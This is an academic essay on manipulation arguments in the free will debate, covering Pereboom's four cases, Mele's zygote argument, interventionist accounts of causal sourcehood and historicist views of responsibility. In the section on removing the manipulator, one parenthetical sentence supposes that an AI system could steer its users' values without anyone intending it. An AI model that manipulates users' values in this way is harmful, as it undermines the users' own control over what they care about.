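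### What a neutral inquirer should conclude

Pereboom replied to McKenna in 2008 by distinguishing two ways of being undecided about Case 4. A confirmed agnostic thinks no further consideration would settle the matter, while a neutral inquirer has no view yet but is ready to form one if something clarifies the question. Pereboom thinks neutral inquiry is the reasonable starting attitude, and that a neutral inquirer should let the manipulation cases influence her. People rarely notice the causes of what they do, and in a 2005 passage that Moore quotes, Pereboom writes that the four cases are partly an attempt to "foreground" such hidden causes. If the inquirer sees these causes operating in Case 1 and judges that Plum is not responsible, she has learned something relevant to Case 4.

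Suppose she begins by giving even odds that Plum is responsible in Case 4. If she is sure that nothing relevant separates the cases, she has to give the same odds in all four, but those shared odds can change. They should fall if she has a strong and trustworthy reaction to the button in Case 1, and rise if she has a strong and trustworthy sense that the ordinary Plum is to blame. The order in which she meets the cases shouldn't matter, so she can't avoid the evidence from Case 1 by starting with Case 4.

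Pereboom is right about this, but his answer depends on a strong and trustworthy reaction to Case 1, which the milder 2014 version of the case may not produce.

### Longer series and the view from inside

Moore tries to strengthen that reaction by starting with a case that no compatibilist would dispute. A scientist fastens a device to Plum's arm and makes the muscles contract, so the arm rises and pulls the trigger of a gun. Plum did nothing, so he is not responsible. The scientist next stimulates the motor neurons that control the arm, then works backwards one neuron at a time into the regions where Plum deliberates. Moore argues that moving the stimulation by one neuron can't make an innocent man guilty. Plum would therefore still be innocent at the end, when the stimulation gives him selfish reasons, a desire to kill White and a wish to be the type of person who has that desire.

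A hard-liner can answer that some of these steps make a large difference to responsibility even though they are small surgical changes. Once the stimulation acts on Plum's deliberation instead of his muscles, what he does begins to depend on his reasons. Compatibilists can also easily excuse Plum in one of Moore's intermediate cases. The device gives him the murderous desire and simultaneously fires his motor neurons, so the desire doesn't seem to be what moves his arm.

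Maria Sekatskaya had already built a series of cases that goes in the opposite direction, from ordinary influence to manipulation. In the first case, a colleague tells Plum something that makes him want to kill White, and he does. In later versions the colleague is replaced by a neuroscientist in disguise, then by a hallucination that a neuroscientist induces, then by a false memory. In the last version the neuroscientist produces the desire directly. If Plum is responsible in the first case and no step changes his responsibility, he is responsible in the last. Moore replies that, at worst for his side, the two series end in a stalemate, which he thinks a simple test can break. On this test, a person is not responsible if forces beyond her control completely cause her to act. But the test is a statement of incompatibilism, so nobody who doubts incompatibilism will accept it as a tiebreaker.

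Sofia Jeppsson defends the hard line by considering Plum's situation from his own point of view. She compares him to the Hologram Doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager*, a computer program whom viewers readily hold responsible because the story leads them to follow his reasons. Jeppsson thinks we should judge real people from their own point of view too. Moore answers with a case in which Plum believes he is on a beach but is really in an operating chair while a scientist stimulates his brain. In that case we use an outside view to correct Plum's own, and Moore thinks we should do the same when Plum kills White.

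The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Plum on the chair is wrong about where he is. The Plum who kills White is right that he is weighing reasons and that different reasons would have led him to spare her, though he may be wrong about why he feels so selfish. Moore's simpler objection is harder to answer. Compatibilists themselves hold that the inside and outside descriptions are both true, so the hard-liner needs to explain why one of them should be given less weight.

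### Fischer and Kearns on Ernie

In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Fischer applies the reversal to Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed as a zygote. He attacks the premise that Ernie is not responsible. A compatibilist can begin with an Ernie whose parents conceived him in the usual way in a deterministic world, and judge him responsible. Mele's second premise treats the two identical Ernies alike, so the compatibilist can conclude that Diana's Ernie is responsible too. The premise supports this inference as well as it supports Mele's, which runs from Diana's Ernie to the ordinary one.

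This reply succeeds as a defence, since it lets a compatibilist reject Mele's conclusion without contradiction. But it gives nobody else a reason to think that Ernie is responsible. Mele is undecided about Ernie, and he could accept everything Fischer says about the comparison without changing his mind.

Kearns says that compatibilists don't have to decide whether Ernie is free, so he takes neither a hard line nor a soft line. He challenges the two premises together by asking whether the manipulation helps to make Ernie unfree. If it does, ordinary people differ from Ernie and the second premise becomes doubtful. If it doesn't, equally determined people whom nobody successfully manipulated should seem just as unfree.

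Kearns tests the second possibility with cases in which Diana's design fails or is altered, all set in deterministic worlds. In one, she miscalculates and Ernie's life is nothing like the one she planned. In another, she makes him without planning or predicting what he will do. In a third, Ernie discovers the plan and carries it out because he is grateful to her, and in a fourth he discovers it and rebels. Kearns expects only committed incompatibilists to think that these Ernies are unfree, and he is probably right. He suspects that the original story persuades readers because the manipulation is covert and successful. In a note he suggests that the rebel could support an argument *for* compatibilism. The argument would be that if the rebel is free, and nothing relevant separates him from other determined people, they are free too. Kearns admits that this argument might have problems much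 like those of Mele's argument.

The dilemma shows that a reader can't apply her intuition about Ernie to everyone without asking where it came from. It doesn't refute the manipulation argument, because manipulation could affect what readers notice without affecting whether Ernie is free. Pereboom says his own cases work this way. On that view, the rebel seems free because his story draws attention away from the causes of his rebellion. Kearns needs a reason to think readers judge more accurately in the stories where the plan fails, and an incompatibilist needs a reason to think the opposite.

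### Does reduced blame suffice?

In 2011 Patrick Todd argued that incompatibilists had taken on a heavier burden than they needed. Imagine a witness to White's murder who knows nothing about the neuroscientists and rates the blame Plum deserves at seven out of ten. She then learns that they programmed him at birth. Pereboom's argument requires her rating to fall to zero. Todd thinks it is enough if it falls at all. De Marco and Cyr set out his argument using Ernie, and in slightly different words it runs:

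1. If Ernie deserves less blame because of his origin, then people deserve less blame if determinism is true.
2. If people deserve less blame if determinism is true, then compatibilism is false.
3. Ernie does deserve less blame.
4. So compatibilism is false.

Premise 2 looks wrong at first, because compatibilists only have to say that determined people can be responsible, and a person who deserves four out of ten on a scale of blame is still responsible. Todd defends the premise by asking what feature of determinism could reduce blame without removing it. One possible answer is that factors beyond our control partly shape our characters. But if determinism is true, they shape our characters entirely, and Todd thinks that if partial shaping is enough to reduce blame, total shaping should eliminate it.

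Hannah Tierney replied that a compatibilist can admit that manipulation reduces responsibility without eliminating it. In *Manipulation and mitigation* (2013), Khoury argues that Tierney's reply fails on its own terms. He instead answers Todd with a parallel argument for compatibilism and maintains that Todd's argument is no more powerful. Since Todd is raising the objection, Khoury counts a tie as a victory for the compatibilist.

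A parallel argument could start from the claim that Ernie deserves *some* blame, even one point out of ten. If nothing relevant separates him from other determined people, then they also deserve some blame when they do wrong, and compatibilism is true. This argument relies on an intuition as modest as the one behind Todd's. A witness who lowers her rating from seven to four accepts the starting point of both arguments, although their conclusions contradict each other.

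Her rating of four favours the compatibilist, because if some determined people deserve some blame, compatibilism is true by definition. Todd has to persuade her that four is an unstable answer and that she should lower it to zero, which means taking back most of the burden he wanted to shed. None of this would persuade a witness who answered zero from the start, so Khoury's strategy can neutralise Todd's new argument but does not affect the original one.

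A compatibilist might also say that manipulation reduces blame by making it harder to do the right thing, a proposal by Montminy and Tinney that De Marco and Cyr summarise. After the neuroscientists press the button, Plum would refrain from murder in only a small proportion of the nearby possible situations where he could gain by killing, so doing the right thing is harder for him than for most people. Difficulty comes in degrees, as a reply to Todd's challenge requires. It also varies between people in a deterministic world, so it explains why the button matters without showing that determinism reduces everybody's blame. But it doesn't reduce Ernie's blame, since Mele stipulates that he has ideal self-control.

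### What the reply costs

Hard-liners who deny that manipulation reduces blame at all must accept some harsh verdicts. Mele describes Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her competing values and implant those of Chuck, a murderer who deliberately trained himself to enjoy cruelty wholeheartedly. Sally wakes with her memories intact and is surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George. She reflects, finds that the desire fits her values, and kills him that afternoon. On Frankfurt's view, the origin of her values doesn't even affect how freely she acts. If she meets Frankfurt's conditions as fully as Chuck does, she deserves, in the basic sense, as much blame for killing George as Chuck does for one of his murders.

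The reply also implies that Chuck would deserve full credit for his charitable acts the next day if the psychologists had instead given him Sally's original values. Some philosophers accept this, but many people will think he deserves none.

In 2004, McKenna offered a way to soften the verdict on Sally. She is as responsible for the killing as Chuck is for his, but she is responsible for fewer things, because Chuck is also responsible for having made himself a killer. This explains why Chuck seems worse overall, but it doesn't reduce what Sally deserves for killing George, which is the part people find hard to accept. Taylor Cyr goes further and argues that compatibilists must treat some people who are manipulated in mid-life as responsible to a lesser degree.

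Fischer tries to separate responsibility from blameworthiness. He thinks a manipulated person can be a suitable candidate for praise and blame even though the manipulation makes it wrong to blame him, or to blame him much. Pereboom denies that someone can be responsible for acting wrongly without being blameworthy for it. Responsibility in this debate means deserving blame for knowing wrongdoing, so it is hard to see how someone could be responsible for knowingly doing wrong without deserving any blame.

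Moore thinks another example shows the problem with this reply more starkly. A casting agent will give Jenni a part only if she sleeps with him. While she hesitates, he slips her a pill that slightly strengthens her desire for the part, and she agrees. Moore says that she meets the compatibilist conditions but hasn't freely consented. He is surely right about the consent, but a hard-liner can agree, because what makes consent valid may differ from what makes a wrongdoer blameworthy. The agent drugged and pressured her, which is enough to invalidate her consent, whether or not she would be blameworthy for a wrong she did under the pill's influence.

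### Pity for the victim and anger at the manipulator

If hard-liners are right, many people misjudge Plum and Sally. One suggested reason is that people pity these characters. Gary Watson's 1987 discussion of Robert Alton Harris, who callously murdered two boys, shows how strong pity can be. Harris was cruelly abused as a child and spent much of his youth in detention. Watson didn't claim that this history had left Harris unable to act responsibly, but he observed that learning about it makes people ambivalent about blaming him. Many people seem to pity Harris and blame him at once, so readers could feel sorry for Sally even if she is blameworthy.

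But pity can't explain both cases. Chuck hardly seems pitiable when psychologists make him kind, and many people still refuse to credit him for what he does next. They seem to think his kindness isn't really his own doing, and Sally would be excused for the same reason. Fischer's suggestion, which covers both cases, is that readers notice that manipulation takes away a person's autonomy and wrongly assume that responsibility requires autonomy. To defend this, he has to say what autonomy is and why someone who lacks it can still deserve blame.

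Anger at the manipulators may also lead readers to excuse Plum. They see that the neuroscientists are to blame for White's death and may infer that Plum is not. That doesn't follow, because two people can each be fully to blame for the same death, as when they plan a murder together.

Philosophers test this explanation by changing or removing the manipulator. Mele suggests making Diana "stark raving mad", so that she is not responsible either. De Marco and Cyr describe a version of Sally's story with no manipulator. Natalie is as sweet as Sally was, until a strange electromagnetic storm over her house changes her overnight in much the same way. She wakes up, deliberates and kills her neighbour. Anyone who still thinks that Natalie is not responsible can't be reacting to a manipulator. They may still be reacting out of pity, though, since Natalie has lost as much as Sally did.

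A related mistake may concern who is entitled to blame the victim. Paul Russell argues that the victim can be responsible even though the manipulator has no standing to blame him. It would be outrageous for the neuroscientists to reproach Plum, and a reader could confuse this with the thought that nobody may. Todd draws the opposite conclusion from a story in which God creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will commit murder in it. God seems to have no standing to blame Ernie, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie is not blameworthy. King replies that if this were the explanation, it would be equally inappropriate for anyone to blame Ernie, whereas God's blame seems especially wrong.

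Natalie's storm can only test reactions to people whose values change in mid-life. If we remove Diana from Ernie's story and suppose that his zygote formed through ordinary chemistry, Ernie is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and whether he is responsible is the original question. Readers who excuse Ernie only when Diana is in the story may be reacting to her, or they may have found a difference between the two versions that a soft-liner could defend.

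## The reply that manipulation differs from ordinary causes

Soft-liners claim that manipulation differs from ordinary causes in a way that excuses Plum and Ernie but nobody else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism, they seem to bear the burden of showing this.

Diana designed Ernie and nobody designed his twin in the second universe, but it is harder to find a difference between them that matters to blame. Soft-liners have mostly appealed to the manipulator's intention, the manipulator's control over what happens, or the damage manipulation does to the victim's agency.

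### Intention and control

In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) mentions several replies, by Barnes, Herdova and others, that appeal to Diana's intention. According to these replies, Diana is in charge and Ernie merely carries out her plan, whereas an ordinary person in a deterministic world carries out only her own plans.

An intention that has no effect can't excuse Ernie. Suppose a spiteful neighbour wanted Ana to become someone who would let her brother down, but did nothing to bring this about. When Ana lies to avoid carrying the furniture, she is no less to blame because the neighbour wanted her to turn out that way.

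Another person's effective intention does not always excuse the agent, either. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026) gave 90 British participants a story in which Adam instructs Ben to attack a woman, who dies of her injuries. On a scale where the two men's scores add up to 100, participants gave Ben 54 points of blame and Adam 46. In later studies, participants blamed the attacker less when the instigator strongly intended the harm. Ben is only a partial guide to Ernie, because nobody engineered Ben's values. But his case suggests that if Diana's intention excuses Ernie, it does so because it governs his actions so completely.

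Usher (2018), in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, uses Kane's term "covert non-constraining control" for this kind of power. The planners in *Walden Two* have this power over the community's members.

In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature settle what Ana does as firmly as Diana settles what Ernie does. A soft-liner who appeals to control therefore has to explain how Diana controls Ernie's act in a way that the past and the laws do not control other people's acts. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias offer an explanation in *Defeating Manipulation Arguments* (2017) that depends on a particular theory of causation.

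### Interventions and stable causes

On the interventionist theory, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003, one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to explain why the theory needs the phrase "in the right way". Barometer readings fall before storms because low air pressure causes both. Suppose an experimenter pushes the needle down whenever she notices that the pressure is falling. Storms will follow her action, but she isn't causing them. To exclude such cases, Woodward requires an intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$ to meet four conditions:

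- It alone sets the value of $X$, cutting $X$ off from its usual causes.
- It does not affect $Y$ by any route that avoids $X$. Giving patients a pill fails this condition if the mere act of treating them helps them recover.
- Nothing that causes the intervention also affects $Y$ by a route that avoids $X$. The experimenter fails this condition, because the air pressure prompts her action and also causes the storm.
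- It leaves the other causes of $Y$ as they were, apart from any that lie on the path through $X$.

None of these conditions mentions a person or a purpose, so a purely natural event can be an intervention.

Causal links also differ in how much they depend on circumstances. In *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, Grinfeld, Lagnado, Woodward and colleagues (2020) call a link robust if the cause would still produce the effect under many changes in circumstances. In one of their examples, a lit match ignites a cask of rum aboard a ship, the ship burns, and an insurance executive ruined by the loss kills himself. The match helped to cause the suicide, but the link is fragile because a single change in the circumstances would have broken it.

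Two causes can make an effect equally likely but differ in robustness. Suppose there are two types of patient, equally common and hard to tell apart, and 20% of each type recover without treatment. One drug raises the recovery rate to 60% in both types. Another raises it to 100% in the first type but leaves it at 20% in the second. Overall, 60% of patients recover with either drug, but the first drug is more robust because it helps both types.

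In experiments by Grinfeld and colleagues, participants held people more responsible for an outcome when their actions would have produced it under a wider range of background conditions, even when the researchers kept the outcome's probability constant. So people seem to consider stability when they decide who brought something about. But the experiments kept the person's intention fixed and did not involve manipulation, so they don't show that stability explains why manipulation excuses anyone.

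### The causal source of an act

Deery and Nahmias define the causal source of an act as the variable, among all its prior causes, that has the most stable link to it. One can make this more exact for a single act. Let $A = 1$ if the act occurs and $A = 0$ if it doesn't. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two values of a possible source $X$, such as Diana's wanting Ernie to do the act and her wanting him not to. The stability of the link is then roughly the range of background circumstances $B$ in which an intervention on $X$ would decide whether the act occurs:

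$$R(X) = \{B : A_{do(X=x),\,B} = 1 \text{ and } A_{do(X=x'),\,B} = 0\}$$

Here $do(X=x)$ means that an intervention sets $X$ to $x$. The source of an act is the cause with the widest range. A person is the source of her act if that cause is her own psychology and it works as compatibilists require.

In a deterministic world, one cause of Ana's lie is that her parents indulged her when she was eight, but this link is fragile. If a blunt friend had told her at fifteen that she was selfish, or if she had later shared a flat with someone who needed looking after, the same childhood might have led to an honest answer. Her present readiness to put her own comfort first has a much more stable link to the lie. It would have led her to lie whether her brother phoned or wrote, and whether he was moving to the second floor or the third. Ana is therefore the source of the lie, although her childhood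 helped to cause it.

Diana's link to Ernie's act is more stable than Ana's parents' link to the lie, because Diana would have adapted. If Mary had lived in another town, or if Ernie had been going to meet different teachers, Diana would have assembled a different zygote and still got the event she wanted. Ernie's psychology at thirty is also a cause of the act, but the link between Diana's wish and the act would hold even under changes that gave him a different psychology. On this account, Diana rather than Ernie is the source of the act. Ernie's twin in the second universe is the source of his own act, although the two men live exactly alike.

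The account seems to treat Plum differently in Case 2 and Case 3. The neuroscientists are the source of the murder if they want White dead and would have changed the signal or the program to suit different circumstances. Plum's community wants to produce a type of person, and the same training could have led to many different lives, so Plum would be the source of the murder in Cases 3 and 4. This answers Pereboom's challenge to find a principled difference between two neighbouring cases.

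An incompatibilist will point out that, given deterministic laws, the complete state of the universe a century before Ana's birth guarantees her lie. That state leaves no background circumstances that could vary and break the link. It therefore looks like the most stable cause of all, and if it is, Ana is no more the source of her act than Ernie is of his.

Deery and Nahmias need a reason to exclude the whole universe. The computer scientist Judea Pearl suggests one in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causation. If a model includes the whole universe, he writes, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left outside to intervene. This is controversial. Reutlinger replies that we can suppose the universe was in a different state and use the laws to calculate what would have followed.

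A soft-liner could also say that the stability of the link between the past and the act has never been tested, because there are no background conditions to vary. But incompatibilists think the past threatens responsibility because it guarantees the act and nobody controls it, not because its link to the act is stable. Nothing in the interventionist theory contradicts the claim that the past guarantees the act or the claim that nobody controls the past.

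### Tierney and Glick's objection

In *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* (2020), Hannah Tierney and David Glick argue that Deery and Nahmias rely on two forms of invariance, or stability, that can conflict. However one resolves the conflict, they argue, the account either gives counterintuitive verdicts about who is responsible or fails as a reply to the manipulation argument.

A causal link can be stable because it holds across many background circumstances, as the link between Diana's wish and Ernie's act does. It can also be stable because it holds across many settings of the cause itself, and in this sense the link between Ernie's psychology and his act is more stable. Changing his values, his beliefs or his trust in a friend's advice, by a little or a lot, would change what he does in a regular way. Diana's wish has only two settings that matter to the story. If the range of settings determines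 who is the source of the act, then Ernie is, and the soft-liner has lost the reason for excusing him.

If background circumstances decide it instead, the account gives the wrong result in ordinary cases. Suppose a fraudster is determined that his adult son will join him, and would beg, bribe or trick him if necessary. He mentions it once over dinner, and the son, who likes money and doesn't much mind defrauding people to get it, agrees at once. The father's wish helped to cause the son's choice, and the link between the two is very stable, because the father would have overcome almost any reluctance, and would have been just as resourceful if he had wanted an honest son. The account implies that the father, not the son, is the source of the choice, even though the son seems to be a willing criminal.

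The story of Adam and Ben supports the same conclusion. Cheung and colleagues observe that the victim would very likely have lived without Adam but might have died even without Ben, since Adam could have hired somebody else. Adam is arguably the more robust cause of her death, yet participants rated Ben as more of a cause, by 58 points to 42.

Deery and Nahmias could hold fixed the means that the father actually used. A single remark over dinner would have failed if the son had been slightly more honest, so the father's link is fragile and the son is the source. But then we should hold Diana's means fixed too. She made one zygote and left Ernie alone for thirty years. If something outside the course of events she calculated had intervened, such as a dog biting Ernie when he was six, that zygote might have grown into a man who never did what she wanted. Diana's link to the act may therefore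 be no more stable than Ana's parents' link to the lie. Holding the means fixed solves the problem of the father's case, but the account then no longer excuses Ernie.

Usher, whose theory shares much of Deery and Nahmias's framework, takes a hard line on Ernie and a soft line on Plum. On Usher's theory, a person is responsible for an effect if she is the *earliest* source of robust causation over it, through an action that serves her long-term interests. How far back robust causation reaches depends on two kinds of process, which Usher calls attractors and bifurcations. An attractor leads to the same result from different starting points, as a marble in a bowl ends at the bottom wherever it starts. At a bifurcation, a slight push can change the result, as it can for a marble on a ridge. Usher holds that bifurcations limit how far ahead a cause can robustly produce its effects.

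This helps explain why someone might treat Plum and Ernie differently. In Usher's version of Case 1, the neuroscientists add a little weight to Plum's selfish reasons every time he deliberates, so they can keep steering him whenever his life could take a different course. Diana, by contrast, acts only once. Usher also lets responsibility vary with robustness, so manipulation can reduce a person's responsibility without removing it. But this theory distinguishes only some kinds of manipulation from ordinary causes, and Mele's argument needs only Ernie's case.

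### Does direct intervention destroy agency?

Demetriou looks for the difference in what happens to Plum himself. If the neuroscientists in the 2001 version leave him nothing to regulate, he isn't really acting, unlike people whose own reasoning leads them to act. This objection largely doesn't apply to the button version.

Buckareff thinks that even the button destroys Plum's agency. His argument starts from a puzzle about intentional action. Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that he only has to loosen his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement they would have justified, but he doesn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this causal deviance.

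Deviance can also involve a second person. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads someone's intentions from his brain and decides to produce the motor impulses that carry them out. The person's body does what he intended, but the neurophysiologist decided whether it would. Buckareff reports wide agreement that the person in such cases has not acted intentionally. He argues that Plum is in the same position, because the neuroscientists intervene directly in a neural process to guarantee its result.

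The comparison is doubtful because Peacocke's neurophysiologist replaces the normal link between intention and movement, whereas Pereboom's neuroscientists press the button before Plum starts to deliberate. Buckareff makes the cases more alike by treating deliberation and decision as parts of one long action. In his retelling, Plum already has a strong desire to kill White but doubts whether his reasons favour it. Even so, the button seems to change what Plum brings to his deliberation rather than take the deliberation over. Similarly, a person still acts when he votes against a proposal, even if a colleague deliberately put him in a bad temper before the meeting, knowing for certain that he would then vote that way.

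This argument and Demetriou's apply only to Case 1, since nobody interferes with Plum's deliberation in the other cases. Pereboom could drop Case 1 and begin with Case 2, but he would lose the case in which Plum's innocence is meant to be most obvious. A reader who excuses the programmed Plum of Case 2 mainly because she has just excused him in Case 1 would have to judge him without that comparison.

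### Removing the manipulator

Pereboom tests soft-line replies with a machine that formed by chance and does to Plum what the neuroscientists did in the first two cases. If Plum is still not responsible, as Pereboom holds, then another agent's intention or control cannot be what excuses him.

The machine is awkward for Buckareff, who holds that a device can destroy agency if it carries out its designer's intentions, because the designer is then intervening by proxy. Since a machine that came together by chance has no designer, Buckareff seems committed to saying that Plum makes a real decision if his machine arose by chance, but not if someone built it. This is hard to believe, because the same signals reach the same neurons in both cases.

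Deery and Nahmias can answer this more easily, because on the interventionist theory a cause doesn't need a mind or a purpose. Whether Plum is the source of the murder depends on whether the machine influencing him would have compensated for changes. Imagine a machine that monitors Plum's brain and adjusts his selfishness until he decides to kill White, as a thermostat adjusts the heating. Its link to the murder is very stable, so Plum is not the source, even though no manipulator wanted White dead. (An AI system could steer its users' values like this without anyone intending it.) Suppose instead that a machine emits one burst of radiation that happens to make Plum more selfish that day, and he kills White. If she had been kinder to him that morning, he would have spared her. This machine's link to the murder is fragile, so Plum is the source.

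This result is better than excusing Plum only when a person is behind the machine. But suppose the self-correcting machine needs just one burst. Plum's thoughts and the burst that influenced them are then the same in both stories. Yet he is the source of the murder in only one of them, because the self-correcting machine would have made corrections if the first burst had failed.

Frankfurt's story of Black, who is ready to take over Jones's deliberation but never does, persuaded many compatibilists that an unused back-up plan doesn't affect responsibility. Deery and Nahmias can point out that Black isn't among the causes of what Jones does, whereas the machine's burst is among the causes of what Plum does. But the burst is also among the causes of what Plum does when the machine can't correct itself.

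Whether Plum still seems innocent without the neuroscientists depends on the case. A single burst of radiation that makes him more selfish than usual is a lot like a bad night's sleep, and few people would excuse a murder because the killer had slept badly. The judgment that Plum is innocent in the button case therefore seems to depend largely on the people pressing the button. In Case 2, a chance machine that sets Plum's dispositions at the start of his life is hard to distinguish from his genes, and part of the argument's purpose was to settle whether people are responsible despite their genes. In the 2001 version of Case 1, Plum seems innocent whatever produces his states from moment to moment, but compatibilists can say that he isn't governing himself.

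A storm changes Natalie overnight from a sweet person into a killer. Her case is harder for anyone who relies on intention or control, because nobody intended the change and nothing would have corrected the outcome if she had stayed kind. She also deliberates before she kills, so it is difficult to say that the storm destroyed her agency. If she is still not to blame, the reason probably has to do with her old values, which the storm replaced before she could assess the new ones.

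### A real difference that may not matter

Even if a soft-liner found a difference that matched everyone's verdicts, that difference might have no bearing on what people deserve. The problem is clearest for stability, because interventionists value stable causes partly for practical reasons. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) reports Woodward's suggestion that information about more invariant causal links is generally more useful for manipulation and control. If Diana's link to the act is more stable than Ernie's, someone who wanted to prevent acts like Ernie's might do better to reason with Diana than with Ernie, but it doesn't follow that Ernie deserves less blame.

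Woodward presents interventionism as a method for reasoning about causes, not as a theory of what causation is, and Buckareff takes Deery and Nahmias's project to be similarly explanatory rather than metaphysical. An explanatory account would suit someone who justifies blame by its effects, since she wants to know where blame would do the most good. But basic desert is supposed to be independent of any good that blame might do, so it would be odd if desert depended on which cause was most useful to know about.

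A soft-liner can answer that we blame people for what their acts show about them. If Diana's wish explains Ernie's act better than his character does, the act mainly reflects on her, as an insulting letter reflects on its author rather than on the postman. But unlike the postman, who doesn't know what the letter says, Ernie knows what he is doing, judges it best and does it for that reason, so his act can reflect on him as well as on Diana.

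On a soft-line view, Diana's Ernie is excused because of something that happened before he was born. He may never learn of it, and it makes him no worse than the other Ernie at reasoning or controlling himself. Origins do sometimes matter even when they make no visible difference. A forged banknote is worthless even if its owner is innocent and nobody can tell it from a real one. But we know why we have a rule against forged money, while soft-liners still have to explain why the origin of Ernie's motives should affect what he deserves.

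## Whether the history of a value matters

Compatibilists who think that origins matter usually point to what a change of values did to the person. They hold that Natalie is not to blame, because the storm changed what she cared about without her having any say. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (De Marco 2022) describes this kind of change as bypassing people's capacities for control over their mental lives, such as the capacity to assess their values and then keep or revise them. An influence that changes someone's values without engaging those capacities bypasses them, whether it comes from a neuroscientist or from the weather.

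This is a form of historicism, the view that responsibility depends partly on how a person came to have the psychology she acts from. Structuralists, such as Frankfurt and Watson, think it depends only on her psychology when she acts. The dispute concerns direct responsibility, so structuralists can accept that a drunk driver who can no longer control the car may be responsible for a crash because he chose to drink earlier.

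### Ann and Beth

The standard example against structuralism comes from Mele, and Cyr retells it in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth, an equally talented colleague, has decided after years of careful reflection that many things matter more than philosophy, and she thinks long days in the office would ruin her life. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive. He then hires brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase whatever competes with it. Beth now stays late to review a manuscript for a journal, which she would not have done before.

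If Ann would deserve some credit for reviewing a manuscript that evening, a structuralist apparently must give Beth just as much, because the two women now have the same relevant psychology. Many people find this hard to believe. Since reviewing a manuscript is respectable, their reaction can't be explained by disgust at a crime, as it might be in the case of Sally, whom psychologists turned into a killer.

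Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, calls historicism "externalism". On his definition, it is true if a person is sometimes responsible for an act partly because of how she came to be in the inner condition that produced it, and would not have been responsible had she reached exactly the same condition in some other way. A single pair like Ann and Beth would be enough to establish this. Mele also uses "value" in a thin sense, on which to value something is to be motivated towards it and to believe it good. This does not require a settled pattern of feeling and conduct, so it is easier to suppose that brainwashers could instil a value overnight.

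### Mele's condition

In 1995 Mele proposed a condition under which a person does not hold a value autonomously. Its core has three parts:

- *Bypassing.* She acquired the value by a route that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life.
- *Unsheddability.* As a result, she can't shed it. Mele explains this roughly as being unable, over a given stretch of time, either to get rid of the value or to weaken it significantly.
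- *No arrangement.* She did not arrange the bypassing herself, as someone does who hires a hypnotist to cure her of a taste for cigarettes.

Beth seems to meet all three. But De Marco points out that the condition concerns holding a value and does not settle who is responsible for acting on it. Someone stuck with a value may still be able to act against it.

Bypassing alone is not enough to excuse someone. Mele imagines Carl, who has resolved to eat no snacks for six months and occasionally gives in. A manipulator flashes a subliminal message that gives Carl an urge to snack no stronger than his usual ones, and he eats a snack. He seems as responsible for this as for any other lapse. Everyday life probably contains many influences of this sort, so if they all excused people, hardly anyone would be responsible for much.

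In *Manipulated Agents* (2019), Mele therefore offered a much narrower condition. Slightly shortened, it holds that a person does not act freely and is not responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

1. For years, until manipulators intervened, her values ruled out her acquiring even a desire to do such a thing.
2. She was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed her values and so made the act attractive.
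4. The transformation ensures one of two things. Either she can refrain only because of other values that the manipulation produced and that are radically unlike the erased ones, or her new values leave her unable to refrain in the way that Martin Luther meant when he said he could do no other.

According to Daniel Dennett, a person with Luther's kind of inability has sound rational control and cannot act otherwise because they see so clearly what the situation calls for.

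Mele's condition fits Sally closely. Cyr takes it to cover Beth too, but this is less obvious, since a person can value many things above philosophy and still want to spend one evening on a manuscript. It doesn't cover Carl, whose values don't change, or Ernie, who had no earlier values to erase. An incompatibilist who relies on Ernie's case could therefore accept the condition in full.

### Ownership and upbringing

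Mele's requirement for responsibility is negative, since it says only that a person must lack a certain kind of past. Fischer and Ravizza require that the mechanism that produces her action be her own, which is a positive requirement because she must already have taken responsibility for that mechanism.

Whether this excuses Beth depends on what counts as the same mechanism. She took responsibility for ordinary deliberation long ago, but never for deliberation from values brainwashers supplied. If the mechanism is the second kind, Fischer would presumably say about her what he says about Plum and the button.

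Mele doubts that the history of a person's view of herself matters as much as Fischer and Ravizza think. In Mele's example, Phil is a kind man who believes, on philosophical grounds, that nobody is a fair target for praise or blame. One night surgeons implant the opposite belief. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and this time thinks he deserves some credit. Few readers would deny him credit because of where his new belief came from. But the surgeons did not change his kindness, so the example does not show that the history of his *values* is irrelevant to whether he deserves credit.

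Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers combine the two approaches. On Haji's view, as Mele reports it, responsibility does not require a past, but if a person has a past, it must be of the right sort. Haji and Cuypers also distinguish an initial stage of childhood from the later stage of a developed free agent. Nobody can require a small child to have assessed her first values, because she has nothing yet to assess them with. Under a two-stage theory, one can instead ask whether her upbringing equips her to assess them later and, once she is an adult, whether any new values bypassed that ability.

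### Agents with no past

Philosophers test positive requirements on imaginary people who have never done anything, whom David Zimmerman calls instant agents. One is Mele's Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, any of which she can shed. If she acts on them at once and is responsible for what she does, responsibility can't require a history of earlier acts.

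Donald Davidson would deny that such a being has any thoughts, because he holds that thoughts depend on the right causal history. Mele's "minutelings" are meant to avoid this problem. Technicians grow a cloned human body, keep it unconscious for years, and then give it a copy of a real adult's psychology, including apparent memories. The resulting person lives for a minute at most. Suppose he immediately has to make a morally serious decision and deliberates just as the original adult would. Mele does not know whether the minuteling is responsible, so he proposes only a negative requirement, which a minuteling satisfies because it has no past.

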